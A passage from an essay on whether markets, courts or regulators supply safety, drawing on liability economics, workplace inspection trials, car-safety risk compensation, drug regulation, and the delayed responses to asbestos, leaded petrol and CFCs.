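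Producers usually know their products and customers better than officials do, which is often a reason to prefer liability to regulation. Suppose half of the machines go to busy workshops, where the 100-dollar guard prevents 450 dollars of harm, and half go to hobbyists, where it prevents only 60. If producers bear all the harm, they will fit the guard only to the workshop machines, for a gain of 350 dollars on every pair of machines. An official who can't tell the two kinds apart has to require the guard on both, which wastes 40 dollars on each hobbyist's machine and reduces the gain to 310. But if only a fifth of the victims can collect, liability leads producers to fit no guards and the gain is zero, so requiring the guard on every machine is much better. Officials also sometimes know more than producers. An agency that collects injury reports nationwide may spot a danger that no single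 company has seen often enough to notice.

The ability of whoever causes an accident to pay for the damage matters most when the accident is large. A company with $10 million in assets can lose at most that amount, even if it causes $1 billion in damage, so its shareholders could reasonably take a gamble that would be terrible for everyone else. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*.

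Liability insurance can encourage care if the insurer can see how careful its customer is, because it will then charge more for carelessness. The boiler insurers who inspected what they insured worked in roughly this way. If the insurer can't observe care, full cover would leave the customer little financial reason to be careful. Shavell says the usual result is partial cover, with less care than would be best. An insurer's assets are also limited, so the judgment-proof problem still arises with insurance, but at a higher level of damage.

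Many victims never sue because they can't trace the harm to its source, because it is spread thinly over many people, or because suing would cost more than it would bring in. In an example from Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a loss of 100 dollars is certain unless the injurer spends 1 dollar on care, which reduces the chance of the loss to 1 percent. Suing would cost the victim 200 dollars, so no victim sues and the injurer doesn't spend the dollar. If victims were sure to sue anyway, the injurer would take care, and the total expected cost would fall from 100 dollars to 4 because losses and lawsuits would be rare.

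Running costs are the last of the four. By the estimates Shavell cites, for every dollar that a victim receives through the courts, lawyers, litigants and the state spend about another dollar or more. Regulation may still cost more, because regulators have to inspect careful and careless producers alike, whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts incur costs only after somebody is hurt.

Shavell thought societies had been fairly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. In his formal model, using both liability and regulation is often best, because regulation sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits pushes the most dangerous producers above it. Liability alone is best only when every victim would sue and every producer could pay in full. This line of economics best explains how the market reading could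 be true, but many serious hazards don't meet its strict conditions.

### Late harms and harms to strangers

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped develop quantum computing, uses the term *market-supplied safety* for safety that companies provide out of commercial interest. His examples include much of the work on making AI systems do what their users want. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) says the market supplies safety well when an accident harms consumers immediately and they can see what caused it. He expects it to do so poorly when the harm appears late, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on third parties or on everyone collectively, as with air pollution.

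Both conditions fit into Shavell's formula. If a harm appears after decades, buyers don't perceive it when they buy, victims struggle to prove what made them ill, and the company may no longer exist when they do. Leaded petrol was a late harm of this kind as well as asbestos. Even a producer that is certain to pay in full has less reason to act, because money it will owe in the distant future costs it less today. If the guard prevents injuries that the producer would pay for 40 years from now, and the producer discounts future costs at 5 percent a year, the 450-dollar saving is worth only about 64 dollars to it:

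450 ÷ 1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 64

Harms to third parties remain a problem even if everyone is perfectly informed. A motorist may know what her exhaust does to other people's lungs and still pay nothing extra for a cleaner engine. The pressure on producers to prevent such harms must therefore come from courts or the state rather than from buyers. One remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm. Its advantage over lawsuits is that the producer pays a little at a time, so it doesn't need enough assets to cover a disaster.

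A tax can make a company take account of the harm it does to strangers, but somebody has to estimate that harm to decide how large the tax should be. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that official estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide have varied widely. The Obama administration put it at roughly 50 dollars, the first Trump administration at under 10, and the Biden administration at over 200. A measure that avoided a tonne of emissions for 100 dollars would look worthwhile only to the Biden administration.

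Fire is Nielsen's main example of safety that people have to supply collectively. He says people deal with fire by changing what surrounds the match, through materials that burn less easily, building codes, and systems that detect and respond to fires, rather than by making safer matches. He writes that the United States was spending more than 300 billion dollars a year on fire safety as of 2014. That figure comes from a study of the total cost of fire, so it may include some fire damage as well as prevention, and it doesn't show how many fires the spending prevented.

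Individual buyers won't supply enough fire safety when much of the benefit goes to their neighbours. Suppose a fire door in a building with four flats costs 300 dollars and prevents 600 dollars of expected damage, 200 of it in the owner's flat and 400 in the other three. No owner will buy one just to protect her own flat. If all four have to buy one, each pays 300 dollars and gets 600 dollars' worth of protection, two-thirds of it from her neighbours' doors. Four neighbours might manage to agree on this, but the owners of every building in a city probably won't. An insurer that covered the whole building would have a reason to insist on the doors, while one that covered a single flat would not. A fire code can require every owner to buy a door without any negotiation, though officials can also write a code that costs more than it saves.

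### What happened when employers had to pay

American workplaces provide a historical test, because state legislatures sharply raised what employers had to pay for accidents. Before then, around 1900, an injured worker had to sue, and usually lost if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the victim was partly to blame. The article *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* cites surveys in which only about half of worker deaths led to any payment. It attributes the dangers of American industry to the low cost of accidents, which led companies to develop their methods without thinking much about safety.

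Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system with *workers' compensation*, under which the employer pays a fixed scale of benefits regardless of fault. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) compares payments under the two systems. Under the old system, the family of a worker killed on the job received an average of about half a year's earnings, counting families who got nothing. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, a family received payments worth about two and a half years' earnings. In Ohio in 1915, only 2.9 percent of the families in one survey received nothing. For all accidents, including minor ones, benefits rose by 75 to 200 percent as a share of payroll.

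If the market reading is right about incentives, deaths should have fallen. The studies that Fishback and Kantor cite found that fatal accident rates fell in manufacturing but rose in coal mining. Deaths are the right measure here because many minor injuries probably went unreported until workers could be paid for reporting them.

Fishback and Kantor suggest that accidents cost more to prevent in some industries than in others. Employers who have to pay more for accidents still won't add a safeguard that costs more than the accidents it prevents. The new laws also reduced what an accident cost the worker, who might then take less care. A factory owner can bolt a guard onto a machine, but if it is expensive to make a mine safer or to watch each miner, the effect on workers could outweigh the effect on employers. This mechanism is a guess, and Fishback and Kantor call their own explanation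 speculation. But the coal result shows that making employers pay more for accidents doesn't always reduce deaths.

Insurance also weakened the incentive. The law rewarded safety only if dangerous employers paid higher premiums than safe ones, and in the early twentieth century premiums only partly reflected each employer's accident record. According to Fishback, most states also let companies insure themselves if they passed a solvency test. These companies kept every dollar they saved by preventing accidents, and the test limited the judgment-proof problem.

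*The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* attributes the rapid spread of workers' compensation laws to employers, workers and insurers all expecting to gain from them. This lends a little support to the view that markets supply safety, because commercial interests backed the change. Still, legislatures had to pass the laws, and for decades beforehand the courts had let employers pay little for workers' injuries.

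### Extra pay for dangerous work

An employer can also pay for danger through wages. Suppose workers want an extra 500 dollars a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed that year. A company with 10,000 workers then pays 5 million dollars a year in extra wages and should expect one additional death a year. It saves money by removing the danger if doing so costs less than 5 million dollars a year, even if no court orders it to pay anything. This works only if the workers know the risk and could take other jobs.

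Comparing safe jobs with dangerous ones is a poor way to measure these wage premiums. People with few alternatives often end up in work that is both badly paid and dangerous, which can hide the premium or make it look negative. A change in the law on accident benefits gives a cleaner test because the work itself stays the same. Fishback and Kantor found that when benefits rose, employers in three dangerous industries recovered part of the cost by paying non-union workers less, but were less able to do so with union members. Wages therefore responded to what workers would get after an accident, as the theory predicts, but this isn't direct evidence that wages fully reflected the risk of having one.

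The fall in manufacturing deaths suggests that wages had not already made employers bear the full cost of accidents. If they had, moving some of that cost from wages to benefits would have given employers no new reason to prevent accidents. Shavell similarly argues that perfectly informed buyers would make liability unnecessary. The fall in deaths isn't conclusive evidence, because manufacturing could have become safer for other reasons during the same years.

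Workers also seem to have been poorly protected under the old system, even if their wages included something for the risk. Households surveyed between 1917 and 1919 had much lower savings in states with workers' compensation than similar households elsewhere, presumably because they needed less in reserve for an accident. They bought only slightly less accident insurance. Fishback and Kantor conclude that workers hadn't been able to buy as much insurance as they wanted, partly because insurers knew too little about individual workers' risks.

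### Do lawsuits make products safer?

Shavell himself came to doubt that stronger product liability leads to fewer injuries. It should if courts are the main reason companies make safe products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the benefits of liability often don't justify its cost for widely sold products. They say in their summary that research hasn't found a significant improvement in product safety from liability. They suggest that companies already have reasons to be careful, because they lose sales when they hurt customers and because regulators often set safety standards. Many victims can also get compensation from their own insurance without a lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell still think liability may be worth having where market forces and regulation are weak.

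Their conclusion is controversial among lawyers, and the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) published a reply defending product liability. Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. A company that sells the same product everywhere is likely to design it for the strictest courts, so people in states with weak liability laws benefit too, and a comparison between states will miss this. Lawsuits can also make a company's internal documents public. If buyers then avoid the product, the lost sales will look like the effect of the market alone, even though a lawsuit contributed to them.

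Even if Polinsky and Shavell are right that lawsuits add little, their two explanations for this support different sides of the dispute. If customers would desert a dangerous brand anyway, that is good evidence for the market reading. If regulators have already forced the product to be safe, that is evidence for the institutional reading. A good test would be a product with well-informed buyers and no safety regulation, but rich countries don't have many of those.

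Liability could also make people less safe by discouraging better products. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones. A new product may be safer overall but dangerous in some new way, and if courts treat new risks more harshly than old ones, companies have less reason to develop it.

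A more basic problem is that courts make producers pay for deaths their products cause but don't reward them for lives saved. Imagine a new car seat that saves ten people who would have died in the old one, but kills one who would have survived. The dead person's family can sue the manufacturer, while the ten survivors owe it nothing beyond the price of the seat, and most will never know that it saved them. Buyers who understand the benefit will pay enough for the seat to cover the lawsuit, but if they don't understand it, liability may keep the seat off the market, even though it would have saved nine lives on balance. Increasing liability to make up for weak market incentives could therefore block some products that improve safety, although this example doesn't show how many have been lost.

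### The market at its best

The view that markets supply safety is strongest for a product that would hurt its own buyers, soon after purchase and in a way that everyone can trace to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must also have enough money to pay for the harm and hope to sell to the same people again. Nielsen mentions toasters and airliners. He sees the billions that Boeing lost over the 737 MAX as a sign that aviation safety is working, because the company had to pay heavily for its failure. But those losses came only after two aircraft had crashed. Governments also certify airliners and can ground them, as they did the Comet, so aviation's record doesn't show how safe the market alone would have made flying.

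Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what he would change if he could change anything. He said he would turn the passenger seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't do it because passengers hate it. Nielsen thinks the choice of such a small improvement is a sign of how strongly the market already demands safety in aviation. It also shows that the market stops supplying safety when customers prefer something else. That is arguably fine here, because passengers who prefer to face forwards are taking a tiny extra risk with their own lives. But the people who live under the flight path don't buy the tickets, so they have to rely on courts and regulators.

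## Do safety laws and inspections reduce harm?

It is hard to tell whether safety rules and inspections prevent accidents. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. These workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look less effective than they are. Inspections can also look more effective than they are, because a year with a serious accident is usually followed by an ordinary one, whether or not anyone inspects. The 1838 steamboat law looked better than it was for this reason. The best studies avoid both problems by using inspections that happened by chance, or nearly so.

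### Random inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others of similar size in the same industries and parts of the state. Relative to the comparison firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 2 to 18 percent for the fall in injuries and 8 to 51 percent for the fall in cost.

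The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if actual injuries fall. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress about the study, said that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. He also said that the fall in injuries in California lasted for at least the five years that the researchers followed the firms.

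The agency picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves because they didn't have the list the agency had drawn from. Levine told Congress that he and his colleagues had analysed the inspections the way scientists analyse a clinical trial, but in a clinical trial both groups are assigned at random. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as only moderate for this reason, although it accepted that injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

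The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales. This is weak evidence that the improvements were cheap, because the estimated effect on sales ranges from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent. Levine also calculated that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between 98,000 and 197,000 dollars over five years. If that is right, many employers were neglecting safeguards that would have paid for themselves, which counts against the market reading. But lower compensation costs account for only about 33,000 dollars of this. The rest depends on a survey in which most business executives put the indirect costs of an injury, such as lost production, at two to five times the direct costs.

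### A true lottery

The same three researchers later studied inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Every year OSHA listed the workplaces that reported the highest injury rates. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. This time the researchers had the whole list, so they could compare the workplaces the software chose with those it did not choose.

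*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports on a trial of 13,251 workplaces. Those randomly picked for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries that kept somebody off work over about four years than those not picked. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Researchers conventionally look for a figure below 5 percent, and Arnold Ventures calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

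The 3 percent figure understates the effect of an actual inspection. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces the software had picked, and within three years they inspected about a quarter of those it had not picked. If inspections reduce injuries, both facts shrink the measured difference between the two groups. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent, which is almost exactly the California figure. But this estimate requires more assumptions than comparing all the workplaces the software picked with all those it didn't, so the smaller and less certain 3 percent result also deserves some weight.

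Employers in the federal study reported their own injuries, and some might hide injuries after an inspection to avoid another one. Johnson and colleagues say in their online appendix that they focused on injuries causing days off work partly because employers tend to report serious injuries more accurately. They also published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable result from many, though they later revised parts of the plan.

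Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used the same OSHA programme without the lottery. They compared workplaces whose injury rates had put them just above the cutoff for the main inspection list with workplaces just below it. These are likely to be similar in most other ways. Being above the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by only 23 percentage points, so the effect of an inspection has to be larger than the difference in injuries between the two groups:

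effect of an inspection = difference in injury rates at the cutoff ÷ difference in the share inspected

Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection prevented about 1.6 injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, or roughly a fifth of the total. But this result depends partly on the data and injury measure used. The effect was much clearer in manufacturing than in other industries, and it was weaker with a broader measure of injuries. A consultancy using a similar method on a single year of data found only a small effect that could have been due to chance, and Li and Singleton found much the same when they used only that year. They note that most earlier studies had found little or no effect.

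These studies suggest that inspecting a dangerous workplace prevents some of its injuries, probably under a tenth. That is much less than the 95 percent falls in Pinker's essay, but it is the effect of one more inspection in a country that already had safety rules and inspectors. The estimate leaves out employers who obey the rules without an inspection, or because they fear one.

### Publicity

Employers in the United States have little reason to fear an inspection, since OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 percent of workplaces in 2016. In 2009 OSHA adopted a cheaper way to put pressure on employers. Whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and the trade press. It didn't announce the cutoff, so workplaces fined just above it were probably much like those fined just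 below it.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to study how other employers responded. After a press release about a fine, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The American Economic Association (2020), in its summary of the paper, compares this with research in which an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. The press release apparently improved compliance more than an inspection did.

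Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. This estimate is uncertain, since Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* put the number at at least 40. Fewer violations also don't necessarily mean fewer injuries, because an employer can correct a paperwork violation without making anyone safer. But Johnson also found fewer inspections prompted by serious accidents at nearby workplaces, which is better evidence that the publicity prevented harm.

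The improvement came only where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that workers used the bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and employers improved safety to avoid a costly dispute. Customers may respond as well. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson was teaching, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its violations. The market and institutional readings are hard to separate here. Pressure from workers and buyers fits the market reading, but they could apply it only because a government inspector had found the violations.

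### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

A safety rule can fail even if everyone obeys it. Drivers who feel better protected may drive faster or pay less attention, which is known as *risk compensation*. In the 1960s the US government began requiring new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, windscreens that resist penetration, and energy-absorbing steering columns. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that these requirements hadn't reduced deaths.

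His argument doesn't require the devices to be useless. Suppose they make a crash 20 percent less likely to kill the people in the car, but drivers take more risks and have 25 percent more crashes. The number of occupants who die stays the same:

1.25 × 0.8 = 1

In this example, the rule makes things worse overall. Drivers get where they are going sooner, but a padded instrument panel does not protect pedestrians from the faster driving, and 25 percent more of them die. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) makes the claim more cautiously, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

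Peltzman worked from national trends in road deaths, and other researchers soon disputed his results. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited studies in which seat belts and the federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some risk compensation, but the direct benefit of the devices appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no sign that drivers had offset the benefit.

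The best case for Peltzman comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. But racing drivers compete to finish first, and can use almost any extra safety to go faster. A commuter stuck behind a lorry has less to gain from driving dangerously and often can't. Ordinary drivers probably compensate to some extent, but it would be surprising if they did so as fully as racing drivers.

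### How to count lives saved by car safety

The most widely quoted figure on the other side comes from the federal road-safety regulator. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Nobody observed these people surviving. Kahane started with the number who actually died and worked out how many more would have died in the same traffic without the technologies. In its simplest form the calculation is

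deaths without the technologies = actual deaths ÷ share of the risk that remains with them

Kahane took his estimates of how well each technology works from the agency's earlier evaluations and applied them year by year to the vehicles on the road. For example, suppose seat belts halve the risk of dying and airbags cut the remaining risk by a fifth. People with both face 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, of the original risk. If 1,000 of them died, 2,500 would have died with neither, so the two technologies saved 1,500 lives. Kahane's estimate of lives saved per year rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

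Kahane's total includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it, and by improvements that no standard ever required, so it isn't an estimate of what the law achieved. Some manufacturers would surely also have fitted more of the required equipment eventually without a requirement. Seat belts account for over 330,000 of the lives, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Belts only help people who wear them, and by 2012, 86 percent of people in cars did. The federal standards got belts into cars, but state laws, police and public campaigns deserve some of the credit for getting people to wear them.

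The calculation also assumes that people would have driven the same way without the technologies. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think this kind of assumption undermines most research on car safety. Researchers usually estimate how well a device works from police reports on crashes. If drivers with airbags crash more often because they feel safe, comparing people who crashed with and without airbags won't reveal it. One common method compares a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same car, so both were in the same crash. But it can't show whether the driver would have crashed at all without the belt.

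This is a good reason to think that 613,501 is too high, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for the technologies to have saved nobody. In 2012 about 21,700 people died in cars and light trucks, and Kahane estimates that roughly 49,300 would have died without the technologies. To cancel that benefit, drivers would have to have more than twice as many crashes of the same severity as they would without the technologies. Apart from Peltzman's own, no test of risk compensation on ordinary roads suggests an increase close to that size.

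Maheshri and Winston cite their 2025 research with Yu as credible evidence that even basic automated driving features can reduce accidents and deaths. But they worry that governments will require such features too soon, based on inflated estimates. They expect the evidence to improve as computers take over more of the driving, because a computer won't drive less carefully when the car has an airbag, as a human driver might.

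### Two drug disasters

In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold it as a syrup. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company hadn't tested the syrup for toxicity, and no law required it to. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

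About two decades later, the law helped keep thalidomide off the US market. From 1957, companies in Europe and elsewhere sold the drug as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. Around 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, withheld approval and kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Her refusal is a good example of the institutional reading, because officials used an existing rule to stop a new danger before they knew what it was, though they had that rule only because an earlier drug had killed people.

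Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 with another law, which mainly added a requirement that manufacturers prove a drug works. This was an odd response, because the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous, and the 1938 law had already kept it off the market. The new requirement therefore has to be judged on its own merits. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, Peltzman argued in 1973 that the harm from delaying new drugs exceeded any benefit by orders of magnitude.

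Fewer new drugs reached American patients after 1962, but critics doubted that the law was the only cause. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers, who would have become more cautious even under the old law. New drugs also became scarcer in other countries during the 1960s. As with steamboats, a before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, and no one has run a randomized experiment on drug laws.

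If the law mostly kept out drugs that didn't work, patients lost little and saved some money. When the FDA later reviewed drugs from before 1962, it removed hundreds of products because their manufacturers couldn't show that they worked. Doctors had prescribed some of these for years, so the market had been slow to get rid of useless drugs by itself. This weakens Peltzman's case, but the review didn't measure how many useful drugs the law delayed or kept off the market.

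### Deaths from caution

Both sides could in principle be right about drugs, since the same test can save lives overall or lead to more deaths, depending on how long it takes. In a made-up example, companies develop ten new drugs. One would kill 5,000 people before doctors noticed, and each of the others would save 300 lives a year. Testing that catches the bad drug prevents 5,000 deaths. Delaying the other nine by one year would lead to 2,700 deaths, so the testing would still save 2,300 lives overall, but a two-year delay would lead to 5,400 deaths, 400 more than the testing prevents.

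Crawford doubts that officials weigh these two kinds of death equally. People blame the FDA when a harmful drug it approved kills patients, but hardly anyone blames it when patients die because it blocked a helpful one, because the patients don't know the drug would have saved them. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls these unnoticed deaths the "invisible graveyard". Crawford adds that slow airport security checks may lead some people to drive instead of flying, and nobody connects the resulting road deaths with the airport. But he thinks societies may not be cautious enough about some risks, such as dangerous germs escaping from laboratories.

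To show that a rule kills people by delaying something, a critic has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, which is as hard as showing that a rule saves lives. Pinker's claim that fear of nuclear power has caused deaths depends on what countries used instead. The claim is strong for a country like Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal, because a reactor that stayed open could have replaced some of that coal. It would be much weaker for a country that replaced its reactors with wind and solar power.

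Genetically modified crops raise the same difficulty. Golden Rice contains added genes that make it a source of vitamin A, and vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Researchers announced the rice in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial planting until the Philippines did in 2021. Supporters blame regulation and campaigners for the delay. However, breeders also needed years to develop varieties that farmers would want to grow, and families can get vitamin A from supplements and other foods. Blaming caution for every death from vitamin A deficiency over those two decades therefore overstates the harm it did, though even a small share of those deaths would be many children.

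### When a rule is worth its cost

Workplace inspections look like good value even if their effect is small. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs society about $53,500 in 2018 prices. An inspection that prevents 2.4 of these injuries would save about $128,000, and one that prevents only 0.8, the lower estimate from Arnold Ventures, would still save about $43,000. A visit cost OSHA roughly $3,400. That figure excludes employers' spending on repairs and equipment, which would have to be large to reverse the result. Conditions favored these inspections because the injuries were common, people mostly knew how to prevent them, and an inspector could see what was wrong by walking through the building.

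The number of injuries that inspections prevent also depends on which workplaces officials inspect. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing workplaces this way. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. Neither method would have required stricter rules, and either would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade they studied.

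A rule is more likely to do more harm than good if it blocks or delays something that would itself prevent deaths. Regulators can reduce that harm without dropping the rule by asking for less evidence when waiting is more dangerous. In 1992, after years of pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA began to approve some drugs for serious illnesses based on early signs that they worked, provided that the manufacturers kept testing them. As a result, some patients got effective treatment years sooner, and others took drugs that turned out not to help.

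## Can harms be foreseen early enough to prevent them?

Drug trials work because most side effects appear within months or years, in a group of patients small enough for doctors to watch. Some technologies do harm too slowly or indirectly for a trial of this kind to catch. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and scholars call it the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

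A technology becomes harder to control as people build other things around it. Refineries, engines and filling stations all have to suit the same fuel, and the companies and workers who depend on that fuel will resist a change. Collingridge called this entrenchment. If his dilemma had no exceptions, laws and engineering practice would always respond too late to slow harms, and the institutional reading would be false for all of them.

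### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 histories of hazards. According to its concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did. The table gives this information for two of those hazards, asbestos and CFCs, and for leaded petrol, which the agency covered in a second volume in 2013.

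| Technology | Wide use began | First credible warning | Main action | Years from warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | late 19th century | 1898 | full British ban, 1999 | 101 |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | 1922 | US phase-out, mid-1970s to 1986 | about 50 to 64 |
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |

The length of the delays depends on which action one counts. Britain limited asbestos dust in 1931, but only in certain factory work, and builders and shipyard workers went on breathing it for decades.

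General Motors wanted an additive that would stop petrol from igniting too early and making engines noisy, and its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) describes the early warnings about the additive. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. When the surgeon general asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, though it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. In October 1924 five workers died within days at a New Jersey plant that made the additive, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. The following year the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly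 everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

Henderson was describing Collingridge's dilemma 55 years before Collingridge. But leaded petrol is an imperfect example of it, because doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Changing course in 1925 would also have been fairly cheap, since the industry was about two years old, New York State had already banned sales, and an alcohol additive worked equally well. But nobody knew how much harm small doses did over many years. A government committee studied the question for some months, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended more research as use grew. For decades, almost all of that research came from the industry or scientists it paid.

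Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's "Kehoe problem", named after the scientist who dominated research on lead from the 1930s and whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Industry scientists treated the lead in people's bodies as normal. Independent researchers showed only in the 1960s and 1970s that it was hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. This remained unknown partly because those with the money to investigate had little interest in doing so.

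At its peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol put about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe. The Nation estimates that about 68 million young children were exposed to toxic levels of lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. Lead lowers children's intelligence and shortens their attention span, and most of the damage is permanent.

American regulators finally cut lead in petrol for two reasons. Carmakers were fitting catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins the platinum in them. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered a reduction on health grounds because it worried that somebody would invent a converter without platinum. Companies fought that order in court and lost. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* dates the disappearance of leaded petrol from the US market to 1986, although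 its sale for road vehicles was not formally banned until 1996. Children's blood lead fell quickly as the air became cleaner. Carmakers adopted the converters to meet a clean-air law, so even the part of this decline that came from the converters depended on regulation.

Asbestos was a slower killer. The cancers it causes often appear 20 to 50 years after someone breathes the dust, so even a prompt response comes late. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each year of work with asbestos will kill 1,000 people 30 years later. When the first of them die, 30 years of exposure have already happened:

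30 × 1,000 = 30,000

Even if a government banned asbestos that same week, about 30,000 people would still die. Britain took much longer, and two decades after its ban, mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, was still killing more than 2,000 people a year there.

CFCs fit Collingridge's dilemma much better. Midgley helped develop them around 1930 as refrigerants, to replace gases such as ammonia that could poison a household if they leaked. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, counts this switch as a case of the market reducing risk, which it was at the time. No safety test in 1930 would have looked for damage to the ozone layer, because nobody knew that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked that out in 1974. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed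 to cut production. The hole should close in the second half of this century.

For about 40 years people did not know that CFCs were harmful, and they acted within 13 years of finding out. They were warned about leaded petrol from the start but took half a century to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, would lead one to expect almost the opposite, though it otherwise makes a good case against treating the dilemma as universal. It argues that a new technology can have familiar dangers. A new kind of engine still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists already understand, and regulators have usually caught up with such dangers, if late. The hardest cases have been those in which the harm came about in a way scientists had yet to discover, such as smog from car exhaust, pesticides that build up in animal fat, and CFCs.

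Three cases can't refute a general pattern, and brain damage from tiny doses of lead was arguably also a new discovery. But the number of companies with something to lose probably mattered as much as the science. A handful of firms made CFCs, and some of them could make the substitutes, whereas leaded petrol involved the oil industry and every existing car. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) separates the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. The assumption of early ignorance was largely false for lead, which was hard to control because the people who warned about it had very little power.

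### An error nobody foresaw

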